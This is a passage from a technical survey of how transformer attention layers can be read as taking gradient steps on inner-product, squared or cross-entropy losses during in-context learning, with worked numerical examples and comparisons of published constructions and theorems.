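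The last term doesn't depend on $W$, so squared loss is the inner-product loss plus a penalty on the size of the prediction. Ren and Liu's penalty applies to the weights and shrinks them in every direction. The penalty on the prediction only affects how the weights act on $k$, and it changes the written value from $v$ to the residual $v-Wk$. If the weights start at zero, the prediction does too, so the two losses give the same first step.

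Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, made squared loss the basis of a general theory of sequence layers. In their account, a layer reads a prompt by fitting a function that predicts each value from its key, and then applies this function to the query vector. Layers differ in how they weight the examples, which functions they allow and how they do the fitting. For a linear function with equal weights, the best fit is

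$$W=\Big(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

provided that the inverse exists. Linear attention keeps the first factor and leaves out the second. This is the single batch step from zero that Sun and colleagues had already identified with linear attention.

In the earlier example with keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and values 1 and −1, linear attention has weights $(0,-1)$, which predict 0 and −1. The inverse factor changes the weights to $(1,-2)$, which predict both values exactly. Linear attention gets the first value wrong because the keys are not orthogonal, so the second pair also affects the prediction for the first key. Wang and colleagues showed that linear attention is an optimal linear memory only when the keys are orthogonal and have length one.

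They tested this on an artificial forecasting problem with no trained parameters. The keys followed a random process in 64 dimensions with correlated components, and each value was the next key, scaled to length one. Linear attention gave the worst forecasts of the layers they compared, even with its output normalised. Exact least squares also did poorly when the process changed a quarter of the way through the sequence, because it kept giving the old data full weight. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new ones.

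Squared loss thus explains where linear attention makes errors, which the inner-product loss can't do because it has no correct prediction to compare with. But this explanation counts any failure to reproduce the values as an error. That was appropriate for the values used in the experiment, but exact reproduction might not be useful in a trained network.

### The delta rule and a repeated key

A layer can also take a step on the squared loss of each pair as it arrives, starting from the current weights:

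$$\Delta W_t=\beta_t\,r_t\,k_t^\top,\qquad r_t=v_t-W_{t-1}k_t .$$

This is the delta rule, where $\Delta W_t$ is the change in the weights, $\beta_t$ the learning rate and $r_t$ the residual. Engineers have long used it in signal processing as the Widrow–Hoff rule or least mean squares. Schlag and colleagues introduced it into linear transformers, in a layer now called DeltaNet. Unlike linear attention, the delta rule subtracts the current prediction from the target value before updating the weights.

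The difference is easiest to see when a key appears more than once. Suppose a key $k$ of length one appears with the value 3, then 5, then 5 again. The table shows what each rule predicts for $k$ after each pair, starting from zero. The second row uses the inner-product loss with a penalty on the weights and a learning rate of 1, so each step halves the old weights before adding the new pair.

| Rule | After value 3 | After value 5 | After value 5 again |
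|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Linear attention with penalty, $\alpha=0.5$ | 3 | 6.5 | 8.25 |
| Delta rule, $\beta=0.5$ | 1.5 | 3.25 | 4.125 |
| Delta rule, $\beta=1$ | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exact least squares on all pairs so far | 3 | 4 | 4.33 |

Linear attention stores the sum of the values, so its prediction of 8 is larger than either one, and repeating a stored pair raises the prediction again. The penalty prevents unlimited growth, but if the value 5 were repeated indefinitely, the prediction would settle at 10. The delta rule with $\beta=1$ replaces 3 with 5 and then makes no further change, because the residual is zero. Irie and Gershman describe the rule as writing only the difference between the new value and the stored one.

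With $\beta=0.5$, each update halves the residual. Song and Chen (2026), in *One Token, Many Lessons*, give the general factor as $1-\beta\lVert k\rVert^2$, so the residual shrinks when $0<\beta\lVert k\rVert^2<2$. They used this by changing how a layer forms its keys and values to make neighbouring pairs more alike. Consecutive updates then act approximately like several gradient steps on the same squared loss. When they intervened on a single token's contribution, they found cases in which that contribution helped later updates reduce an earlier pair's residual.

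The delta rule is sensitive to order, unlike linear attention and least squares. If the value 5 came before 3, the rule with $\beta=1$ would end at 3. This is appropriate when new information replaces old, but if the two demonstrations are equally reliable measurements of the same quantity, their average of 4 would be a better prediction. If 3 and 5 kept alternating, the rule with $\beta=0.5$ would eventually move between about 3.67 and 4.33.

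### Which loss researchers assign to linear attention

Researchers disagree about which of the two losses belongs to linear attention. *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Miras, a framework that also describes sequence layers as memories that map keys to values. The paper assigns the inner-product loss to linear attention and squared loss to DeltaNet. In its derivation, each linear attention update minimises $-2\,v_t^\top Wk_t+\lVert W-W_{t-1}\rVert^2$, where the second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The minimiser is $W_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$, which is exactly the linear attention update. The paper says that Wang and colleagues' approach fits many modern recurrent layers into the regression family only approximately, after additional simplification.

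Both losses describe linear attention exactly. Each update is a gradient step on the inner-product loss, whatever the current weights are. Squared loss gives only the total of these updates, and only if every residual is computed at zero weights. When a new token arrives, one therefore has to imagine the layer starting again from zero with a batch one pair larger.

The requirement to start from zero also conflicts with Dai and colleagues' rewriting, in which the starting weights are $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$. From there, a squared-loss step towards the values would add $(v_i-W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}k_i)\,k_i^\top$ for each demonstration token, whereas linear attention adds $v_ik_i^\top$. Treating the query's own tokens as further training pairs lets the weights start at zero. But this puts the query and the demonstrations in the same training set, so the step no longer separates what the model learned from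 the demonstrations from what it would have done without them. Keeping that separation, with the values as targets, requires the inner-product loss.

Both conventions remain in use. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) assigns linear attention a "negative correlation loss" and DeltaNet a reconstruction loss. Song and Chen describe linear attention as a batch gradient step on squared error, starting from zero. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also builds on test-time regression, using a layer that fits several linear functions at once and updates each by its own prediction error. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) contrasts the delta rule with the plain additive update, under which the stored matrix grows without bound.

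Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, built layers from both losses. They note that adding a penalty on the weights to the inner-product loss makes old content decay. Squared loss is curved, so too high a learning rate makes the step overshoot and raises the loss on the current pair. The unpenalised inner-product loss is linear, so a higher rate always lowers it further, and limiting the rate only keeps the stored numbers manageable. Representative layers of both kinds were competitive in language modelling, so a layer can be useful without a residual.

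*Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning* keeps the additive memory of linear attention and adds a second memory that accumulates the residuals $v_t-W_{t-1}k_t$. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, this lowered perplexity compared with a similar layer without the second memory. But the second memory also lets the layer store more information, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain comes from correcting errors.

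Even the delta rule's formula does not guarantee that a layer corrects errors on task labels. Its residual is the error in predicting one projection of a token from another projection of the same token. To learn that a review is positive, the layer would need a key that represents the review and a value that represents the word "positive", which usually comes later in the prompt. Earlier layers can bring the two together, and so can a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. According to Wang and colleagues, this convolution lets a layer store pairs of neighbouring tokens. Zhang and colleagues pair each value with the previous token's key by design. With such a pairing, the value at a label token becomes the target for the text just before it, and the residual could be an error on the label.

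### Softmax attention as an exact minimiser

Squared loss also gives an account of softmax attention in which no gradient step takes place. Wang and colleagues consider a single constant vector $m$ as the prediction for a given query vector $q$, and choose it to minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,\lVert v_i-m\rVert^2,\qquad s(k_i,q)=\exp\!\big(k_i^\top q/\sqrt d\big).$$

The minimiser is the average of the values weighted by $s$, which is the output of softmax attention, so the layer reaches the minimum directly, with the values as targets. For two identical keys with values 3 and 5, it outputs 4. This is Nadaraya–Watson regression, a form of local regression in which nearby examples count more. The weights depend only on distance if all keys and query vectors have the same length, which some models ensure by normalising them. Otherwise a long key can receive a large weight without being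 close to the query vector, although the output still minimises the weighted loss. The same layer therefore takes one step on an unbounded loss in Ren and Liu's theorem and reaches the exact minimum of a bounded one here. The two results also use different variables, since Ren and Liu change a weight matrix, while Wang and colleagues fit a separate constant for every query.

The table lists each loss for a single key-value pair, except where it shows a sum. The learning rate is 1 for everything except the delta rule.

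| Loss | Update or output | Residual in the update? | Minimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product: $-v^\top Wk$ | $W+vk^\top$ | No | None, unless the loss is constant |
| Inner product with penalty: $-v^\top Wk+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ | $(1-\alpha)W+vk^\top$ | No | Yes, but its predictions generally differ from the values |
| Squared, one batch step from zero: $\frac12\sum_i\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2$ | $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ | Yes, but equal to the value because the prediction is zero | Yes, though one step rarely reaches it |
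| Squared, one pair at a time: $\frac12\lVert v-Wk\rVert^2$ | $W+\beta(v-Wk)k^\top$ (delta rule) | Yes | Yes |
| Query-weighted squared distance: $\frac12\sum_i s(k_i,q)\lVert v_i-m\rVert^2$ | $m=\sum_i s(k_i,q)\,v_i\big/\sum_j s(k_j,q)$ (softmax attention) | No update takes place | Yes, and it is the layer's output |

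## Constructions that put a label error in the values

Some researchers start from the squared error on the demonstrations' labels and look for attention weights that take a gradient step on it. The values in an attention head with these weights are label errors by construction, so the loss is known to be the squared error. It is less clear whether training produces such weights, and when a label error differs from a plain copy of the label.

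### Weights for one step on squared error

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, needed only a single linear attention head. They wanted to fit a linear function $Wx$ to $N$ demonstrations by descending the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

One gradient step from $W_0$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

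$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

Each demonstration occupies one token, the vector $(x_i,y_i)$, with the input stacked on top of the label. The head's matrices have blocks that match these two parts:

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the head's output before the layer adds it to the token. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix writes nothing in the input's slot and $W_0x_i-y_i$ in the label's slot. This is the starting weights' prediction minus the label, which is the residual with its sign reversed. The layer therefore changes each token as follows:

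$$\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\ y_j\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\ y_j\end{pmatrix}+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i\begin{pmatrix}0\\ W_0x_i-y_i\end{pmatrix}x_i^\top x_j=\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\ y_j-\Delta W x_j\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sign is reversed so that a second layer with the same value matrix will compute the updated error. After the gradient step, the residual on demonstration $j$ is $y_j-(W_0+\Delta W)x_j$, and subtracting $\Delta Wx_j$ from the label while leaving $W_0$ alone gives the same residual. For the query, however, $\Delta Wx$ has to be added to the starting prediction. Since the head applies one rule to every token, von Oswald and colleagues store the query's starting prediction with a minus sign, as $(x,-W_0x)$. After the layer, the query's label slot holds $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$, and multiplying it by −1 gives the updated prediction.

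In the example from the start of the report, the starting weights are $W_0=(1,0)$, the demonstrations have inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with labels 3 and 0, and the query input is $(2,1)$. With $\eta=1$ and two demonstrations, $P$ multiplies by 0.5.

| Token | Input | Label slot before | Value | Label slot after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | $(1,0)$ | 3 | $1-3=-2$ | 2.5 |
| Demonstration 2 | $(1,1)$ | 0 | $1-0=1$ | 0 |
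| Query | $(2,1)$ | −2 | None | −2.5 |

The query's scores with the two demonstrations are 2 and 3, so the head adds $0.5\,(-2\cdot2+1\cdot3)=-0.5$ to the query's label slot, bringing it to −2.5. Reversing the sign gives 2.5, the same prediction as the explicit gradient step. In a second copy of the layer, the demonstrations' values would be $1-2.5=-1.5$ and $1-0=1$. These are the errors of the updated weights $(1.5,-0.5)$, which predict 1.5 and 1 for labels of 3 and 0. So a stack of $K$ such layers takes $K$ gradient steps on the same loss.

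The query token supplies no key or value. If it did, its value would be $W_0x-(-W_0x)=2W_0x$, and the query would act as another demonstration with a meaningless error. In the example, this would change the answer from 2.5 to −7.5. The problem disappears when $W_0=0$, because the query's value is then zero.

### Copying a label or signalling an error

With $W_0=0$, a demonstration's value is $-y_i$, and the prediction after the final change of sign is

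$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

Because the weights start at zero, this is a step on both squared error and the inner-product loss. It is also a sum of copied labels, weighted by how similar each input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues call this kernel smoothing but consider the description too narrow because it comes from looking at only one layer.

A second layer does separate the descriptions. If $W_0=0$ in the example, the first layer predicts $0.5\,(3\cdot2+0\cdot3)=3$. It also changes the demonstrations' label slots from 3 and 0 to 1.5 and −1.5, the residuals of the new weights $(1.5,0)$. The second layer uses these residuals to change the prediction by $0.5\,(1.5\cdot2-1.5\cdot3)=-0.75$, to 2.25. If the first layer had updated only the query's token, the second would use the original labels, add 3 again and predict 6, the same result as a second step on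 the inner-product loss. The correction of errors therefore depends on changes to the demonstrations' own tokens, which do not show in the output of a one-layer model.

### An error that appears only at the readout

Dherin and colleagues gave a version in which the attention head computes no error at all. Their value matrix is the identity, so each value is the whole token $(x_i,y_i)$. The keys are $-\eta x_i$, which supply the learning rate and the minus sign, and the query token is $(x,0)$. A linear layer with weights $[\omega_0,-1]$ then reads the attention output, where $\omega_0$ holds the starting weights of the regression. Applied to a value, this readout gives

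$$[\omega_0,\,-1]\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\ y_i\end{pmatrix}=\omega_0x_i-y_i .$$

In the numerical example, the values are $(1,0,3)$ and $(1,1,0)$. The loss here is a sum over demonstrations, so the matching learning rate is 0.5. Attention adds $-0.5\,[2\,(1,0,3)+3\,(1,1,0)]=(-2.5,-1.5,-3)$ to the query token $(2,1,0)$, which gives $(-0.5,-0.5,-3)$. Applying the readout $[1,0,-1]$ gives 2.5, as before.

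Someone who inspected only this attention head would find stored demonstrations but no sign of a prediction. A search for label errors in a trained model therefore has to include the weights that read the values, because the subtraction can happen there.

The version also shows how an implicit update can change the prediction on a query by the same amount as a label-fitting step without being equal to that step. The implicit weights of Dherin and colleagues are those of the readout, and the smallest change to them that replaces the demonstrations is $(0.2,0.1,0)$. The least-squares step on $\omega_0$ is $(0.5,-0.5)$. Both add 0.5 to the prediction on the query $(2,1)$, but on an input of $(1,0)$ the smallest change would add 0.2 and the least-squares step would add 0.5. The smallest change is the projection of the least-squares step onto the query, so it keeps only the part of the step that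 affects the prediction on that query. Dherin and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof, since they chose the weights to make it work.

### What the constructions assume

Both constructions need conditions that the general rewriting of linear attention does not.

| | Von Oswald and colleagues | Dherin and colleagues | General identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Input and label together in one token | Input and label together in one token | Any tokens |
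| Value of a demonstration | $(0,\,W_0x_i-y_i)$ | $(x_i,y_i)$, from which the readout forms $\omega_0x_i-y_i$ | Any vector |
| Key | $x_i$ | $-\eta x_i$ | Any vector |
| Starting weights | $W_0$, the same for every prompt | $\omega_0$, the same for every prompt | $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, which changes with the query |
| Task | Predict a numerical label from a linear function | Predict a numerical label from a linear function | None |

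The requirement that input and label share a token is the most obviously unrealistic one for language. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an earlier attention layer can bring them together. They put inputs and labels in alternating tokens, $x_1$, $y_1$, $x_2$, $y_2$ and so on, and attached to each a positional encoding, a vector that marks its place in the sequence. They constructed a layer in which each input's token attends to the next position and copies the label from it. Either linear or softmax attention can do this in principle.

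A two-layer attention-only model was trained on the alternating tokens to see whether training finds this arrangement. Its final loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two, as expected if the first layer was copying. Shortly before the loss dropped to this level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to the others. Training took about ten times as long as in the experiments with combined tokens, and it worked only with a softmax in the first layer. This is good evidence for copying in a small model. In a GPT-style model, where tokens can't attend to later ones, the label's token would have to copy the input from the token before it.

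The restriction to linear functions is easier to relax. If a feedforward network $m$ transforms the inputs before attention, the same weights implement a gradient step on $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\lVert Wm(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2$, which is linear regression on learned features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, giving the model 10 points from each wave. The trained transformer's predictions were close to those of a feedforward network whose output layer had taken one gradient step on the same points. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2026) also starts from the one-step result for linear tasks, then turns to nonlinear ones.

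Softmax attention is a larger obstacle, since a single softmax head failed to match gradient descent even after tuning. Von Oswald and colleagues explained this by approximating the exponential $e^s$ as $1+s$, which gives every demonstration an unwanted constant weight on top of its score. Two heads can cancel the constant by subtraction. A trained two-head layer came closer to the construction, but still matched it less well than linear attention did.

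In all these variants, the value matrix stays fixed after training, so $W_0$ can't adapt to the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object more generally in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that hand-constructed weights have properties that real language models lack.

### Whether training finds such weights

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks to minimise the squared error on the query's label. Each prompt had 10 demonstrations, with 10-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and labels generated by a new random weight vector. For comparison, they took the constructed layer with $W_0=0$ and searched for the learning rate that gave it the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

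Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two layers on another 10,000 tasks. They measured the distance between the layers' predictions and compared the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query input. For a linear function, this derivative is the implicit weight vector. The cosine similarity between the layers' weight vectors was close to 1, and their losses were the same. When they made the inputs or the task weights larger than in training, both layers got worse by the same amount. This is more informative than agreement on familiar tasks, because two different methods would be unlikely to fail in the same way.

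They also examined the attention weights directly. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this scaling, the trained products visibly matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss, which would be unlikely if the two sets implemented different algorithms.

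Because $W_0$ was zero in all of these comparisons, they can't distinguish a label error from a copied label, but applying the layer repeatedly can. Von Oswald and colleagues applied the trained layer up to 50 times, although they had trained it for a single application. The trained and constructed layers both diverged quickly at full strength, but when each update was multiplied by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily and by the same amount. A layer that kept adding the original labels would have moved steadily away from the answer, so the trained layer must have been correcting the demonstrations' label slots as the construction does.

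The match with plain gradient descent is weaker in deeper models. Trained models with two or more layers achieved a lower loss than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced their behaviour with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each layer by $x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where $X$ holds the inputs as columns. This evens out the curvature of the loss, so one learning rate suits more directions. For a model with five separate layers, they had to fit a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, 10 numbers in total. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. Because so much was fitted, the results are better evidence that the model descends squared error in some form than that it uses any exact set of weights.

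### The optimal single layer

For a single layer, there is also a proof. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied linear attention trained on tasks with weight vector $w$, inputs and label noise all drawn from normal distributions, where $w$ and the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance. They proved that every layer with the lowest possible training loss predicts

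$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x$$

for one particular $\eta$. If the labels have no noise, their formula for $\eta$ works out to $1/(n+d+1)$ for $n$ demonstrations with $d$-dimensional inputs, so 10 demonstrations in 10 dimensions give 1/21.

The best possible predictor for these tasks is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It requires a matrix inverse, which one linear attention layer can't compute. Mahankali and colleagues first showed that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weight vector and the ridge solution. They then replaced the ridge solution with $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$ and showed that this changes the loss only by another constant. The replacement relies on a label being as likely to be positive as negative, which makes every term with an odd power of the labels average to zero.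 The loss is therefore lowest exactly when the implicit weight vector equals $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$.

Changing the distribution of the inputs affects the algorithm much more than changing how the labels depend on them. If some input directions vary more than others, the optimal layer takes a preconditioned step, multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix. Even if the labels come from a random neural network, the optimal layer still takes one gradient step on the squared error of a linear model, although that model cannot fit the labels. This holds if the distribution satisfies conditions such as being unaffected by rotations of the inputs. Mahankali and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture, which does not let the layer use more complicated structure.

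The theorem determines the layer's predictions, which contain labels with no starting prediction subtracted. In Mahankali and colleagues' example weights, each value is $\eta y_i$. Their result is therefore as compatible with the inner-product loss as with squared error, although they describe it only as a least-squares step.

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, showed how training arrives at such values. They split the output matrix into a block $p_1$, which multiplies the demonstrations' inputs, and a block $p_2$, which multiplies their labels. Only $p_1$ could subtract $W_0x_i$. When $p_1$ starts at zero, its expected gradient is also zero, so training does not tend to move it, and in their simulations small nonzero starting values shrank towards zero. The rest of the layer converges to a preconditioned step, learning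 the input directions with the largest variance first. Their tasks also had weights that average to zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found that if the key and query weights form a single matrix, training on in-context regression has only two fixed points and the loss drops abruptly once.

### Tasks with a shared component

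If a model's tasks average to zero, zero is the best prediction before it has seen any demonstrations. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) studies tasks whose weight vectors vary around a nonzero mean $\beta^*$. This mean is the natural choice for $W_0$, and with this choice the residual $y_i-\beta^{*\top}x_i$ differs from the label $y_i$.

A linear attention layer can subtract $\beta^{*\top}x_i$ from each label, because the value matrix can store $\beta^*$. But its prediction also needs the starting term $\beta^{*\top}x$ for the query, and in this setup the query's label slot contains zero. In the numerical example, a layer with the right errors but without the starting prediction of 2 would output 0.5 instead of 2.5. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that the lowest error linear attention can reach exceeds that of a block with an added linear layer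 by at least

$$\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta^{*\top}x)^2\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations. For a given $\beta^*$, the gap shrinks as the prompt gets longer, since a single step from zero comes closer to the right weights when it has more data.

The added linear layer supplies the missing term. The best such block predicts

$$\hat y=\Big(\beta^*-\frac{1}{M}\,\Gamma X^\top(X\beta^*-y)\Big)^{\!\top}x,$$

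where the rows of $X$ are the demonstrations' inputs, $y$ is the vector of their labels and $\Gamma$ is a fixed matrix. This is a preconditioned gradient step on squared error that starts from $\beta^*$. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also worked out which weights achieve it. If the inputs vary in every direction, the weight on each demonstration's input must be $-\beta^*$ times the weight on its label. Each demonstration therefore contributes a multiple of $y_i-\beta^{*\top}x_i$.

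This is a much clearer case of error correction than the results with zero mean, because the optimal block subtracts a prediction from the label. A block trained on tasks with a different mean would subtract a different prediction. However, the block uses the average task's prediction for every prompt. The theorem also describes the optimal weights, which training may not reach. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved convergence only when training adjusts $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ directly, and left open whether training the full block converges.

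The gap also appeared in a small six-layer GPT-2 model trained with and without its feedforward layers on 20-dimensional tasks with 40 demonstrations. When the mean was zero, the loss was 0.003 with feedforward layers and 0.024 without them. When every entry of the mean was 10, the loss was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without them. These models use softmax attention and have several layers, so a good starting prediction matters outside the theorem's setting of a single linear layer.

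Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, looked for a smaller repair and first tried adding attention heads. In 10 dimensions, the loss stopped falling once there were 11 heads, as they had proved it would, but it remained above that of one gradient step from the mean. The gap grew in proportion to the squared length of the mean. They then replaced the zero in the query's label slot with a trainable linear guess, $w^\top x$. A single head with this guess matched the gradient step. When the mean was zero, a nonzero guess made the layer worse.

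Xie and colleagues also state a theorem that, with a nonzero mean and unlimited demonstrations, no setting of the attention weights is a stationary point of the training loss. This seems to conflict with the shrinking gap found by Zhang, Wu and Bartlett. In Xie and colleagues' setup, the labels have no noise and the inputs have identity covariance, so with unlimited demonstrations a gradient step from zero recovers the task exactly. The layer then has no error, so the gradient of the training loss is zero. Xie and colleagues' experiments used only 10 demonstrations and don't depend on the theorem.

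### Cross-entropy from zero weights

Labels such as "positive" and "negative" are categories, and the usual loss for these is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose a linear layer produces one score per class, $z_i=Wx_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Let $y_i$ be the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other $C-1$ classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is $p_i-y_i$, so the error signal is

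$$e_i=\eta\,(y_i-p_i).$$

It has the same form as the error signal of squared loss, with the predicted probabilities in place of the raw scores. When the weights are zero, every class has probability $1/C$, and the two signals are

$$e_i^{\mathrm{CE}}=\eta\Big(y_i-\frac1C\mathbf 1\Big),\qquad e_i^{\mathrm{SQ}}=\eta\,y_i ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. They differ by $\eta/C$ in every entry. After one step, the scores for a query $x$ therefore differ by $\frac{\eta}{C}\sum_i x_i^\top x$, which is the same number for every class. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change a softmax, so both losses give identical probabilities if the learning rates are equal.

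In an example with three classes, the input $(1,0)$ has class 1, the input $(1,1)$ has class 2, the query is $(2,1)$ and the learning rate is 0.5. The squared-loss step gives the scores $(1,1.5,0)$. The cross-entropy step gives about $(0.17,0.67,-0.83)$, which is 0.83 lower in each entry. The table shows the three class probabilities as both procedures continue. The squared-loss procedure applies a softmax to its scores only at the end.

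| Steps | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.47, 0.17 | 0.31, 0.63, 0.06 |

The second step differs because the predictions that determine the error signals are no longer equal across classes. For the first demonstration, the squared-loss residual is $(0.5,-0.5,0)$, while the cross-entropy residual is about $(0.62,-0.38,-0.23)$. The squared-loss residual for class 3 is zero because that class's score is already at its target of zero. Cross-entropy continues to push the score down as long as the class has any probability.

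A single attention layer with one-hot labels as its values thus gives predicted probabilities that are consistent with a gradient step on squared loss, cross-entropy or the inner-product loss. Determining which loss the model follows requires a nonzero starting point or a further step.

### Cross-entropy over several layers

For squared loss, a further step needs the current prediction, which a linear layer supplies directly. Cross-entropy needs a softmax over the classes for every demonstration. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, built a network that does this exactly. (Von Oswald and colleagues did not analyse classification, but pointed to an existing weight construction for logistic regression by Zhmoginov and colleagues.)

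Their classes have embeddings, learned vectors $u_c$ like those that represent words in a language model. The network computes a vector $f(x)$ for each input and gives class $c$ the score $u_c^\top f(x)$. One gradient step on the cross-entropy of $N$ demonstrations changes this vector by

$$\Delta f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\Big(u_{y_i}-\sum_c p_i(c)\,u_c\Big)\,\kappa(x_i,x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $y_i$ is now the class of demonstration $i$, $p_i(c)$ is the current probability of class $c$ for that demonstration, and $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two inputs. In attention terms, $\kappa$ is the attention weight and the bracket is the value. It contains the embedding of the correct label minus the embedding the model currently expects.

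Each token has four slots, for the input, the label's embedding, the expected embedding and the current $f$. A self-attention head subtracts the expected embedding from the label's embedding and adds a weighted sum of these differences to $f$. Another head erases the old expected embedding. A cross-attention layer then computes the new one by comparing $f$ with the embeddings of all the classes, since the expected embedding is an average under softmax weights, which is what attention outputs. Repeating this block $K$ times takes $K$ gradient steps. Because every token keeps its own current prediction, the error does not depend on a value matrix that stores $W_0$.

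When $f$ starts at zero, the expected embedding is the plain average $\bar u$ of the class embeddings. If this average is zero, copying the label's embedding into the value gives exactly the cross-entropy error signal. Wang, Convertino and colleagues take this as a reason why transformers naturally represent tokens by embeddings. This match also means that a copied embedding is not evidence of error correction.

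If the average embedding $\bar u$ is not zero, subtracting it can change the probabilities even in the first step. Suppose there are two classes with one-dimensional embeddings 1 and 3. Without the subtraction, a demonstration of class 1 that resembles the query raises $f$, which raises the score of class 2 three times as much as that of class 1. After subtracting the average of 2, the same demonstration lowers $f$ and makes class 1 more likely, as it should. The subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged only if $\bar u$ has the same inner product with every class embedding, as it does for one-hot vectors.

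Wang, Convertino and colleagues proved that, under symmetry assumptions about the data and restrictions on the attention weights, weights of this form are a stationary point of the training loss. Training could stop there, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. They also built the structure into networks, which they trained to classify images and generate children's stories. On the stories, the networks performed about as well as a comparable transformer with far more parameters, and a single block was often almost as good as several. A single block takes only one step, so it can store the centred embeddings $u_{y_i}-\bar u$ in advance and leave out the cross-attention layer. The success of this design doesn't show that an ordinary transformer finds the same solution. GPT-style models have no cross-attention layer over the class embeddings, so their other layers would have to compute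 the expected embedding.

Later work applies the same idea to other kinds of prompt. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) considers prompts in which only a few inputs have labels. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat every position in a sequence as a demonstration whose input is the last $n$ symbols and whose class is the next symbol. They proved that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$ can take a similar number of full gradient steps on the cross-entropy of these predictions. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. When they compared 12 pretrained language models with gradient descent on cross-entropy, gradient descent on squared error and several other methods, no single method matched the models' predictions in every setting.

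## In-context updates that are not the gradient of any loss

Any single update is a gradient step on some linear loss, so checking whether a learning rule follows the gradient of a loss requires several updates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for predicting future rewards, generally doesn't follow the gradient of any loss. A transformer can still carry out TD learning while it reads a prompt, and small transformers learn to do so in training.

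### A test for repeated updates

Suppose a process changes the weights again and again, and let $G(W)$ be the change it makes when the current weights are $W$. If these changes are gradient steps on one fixed loss, then $G(W)=-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(W)$ for every $W$. Listing the weights as $w_1,w_2,\dots$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial G_a}{\partial w_b}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_a\,\partial w_b}=\frac{\partial G_b}{\partial w_a}.$$

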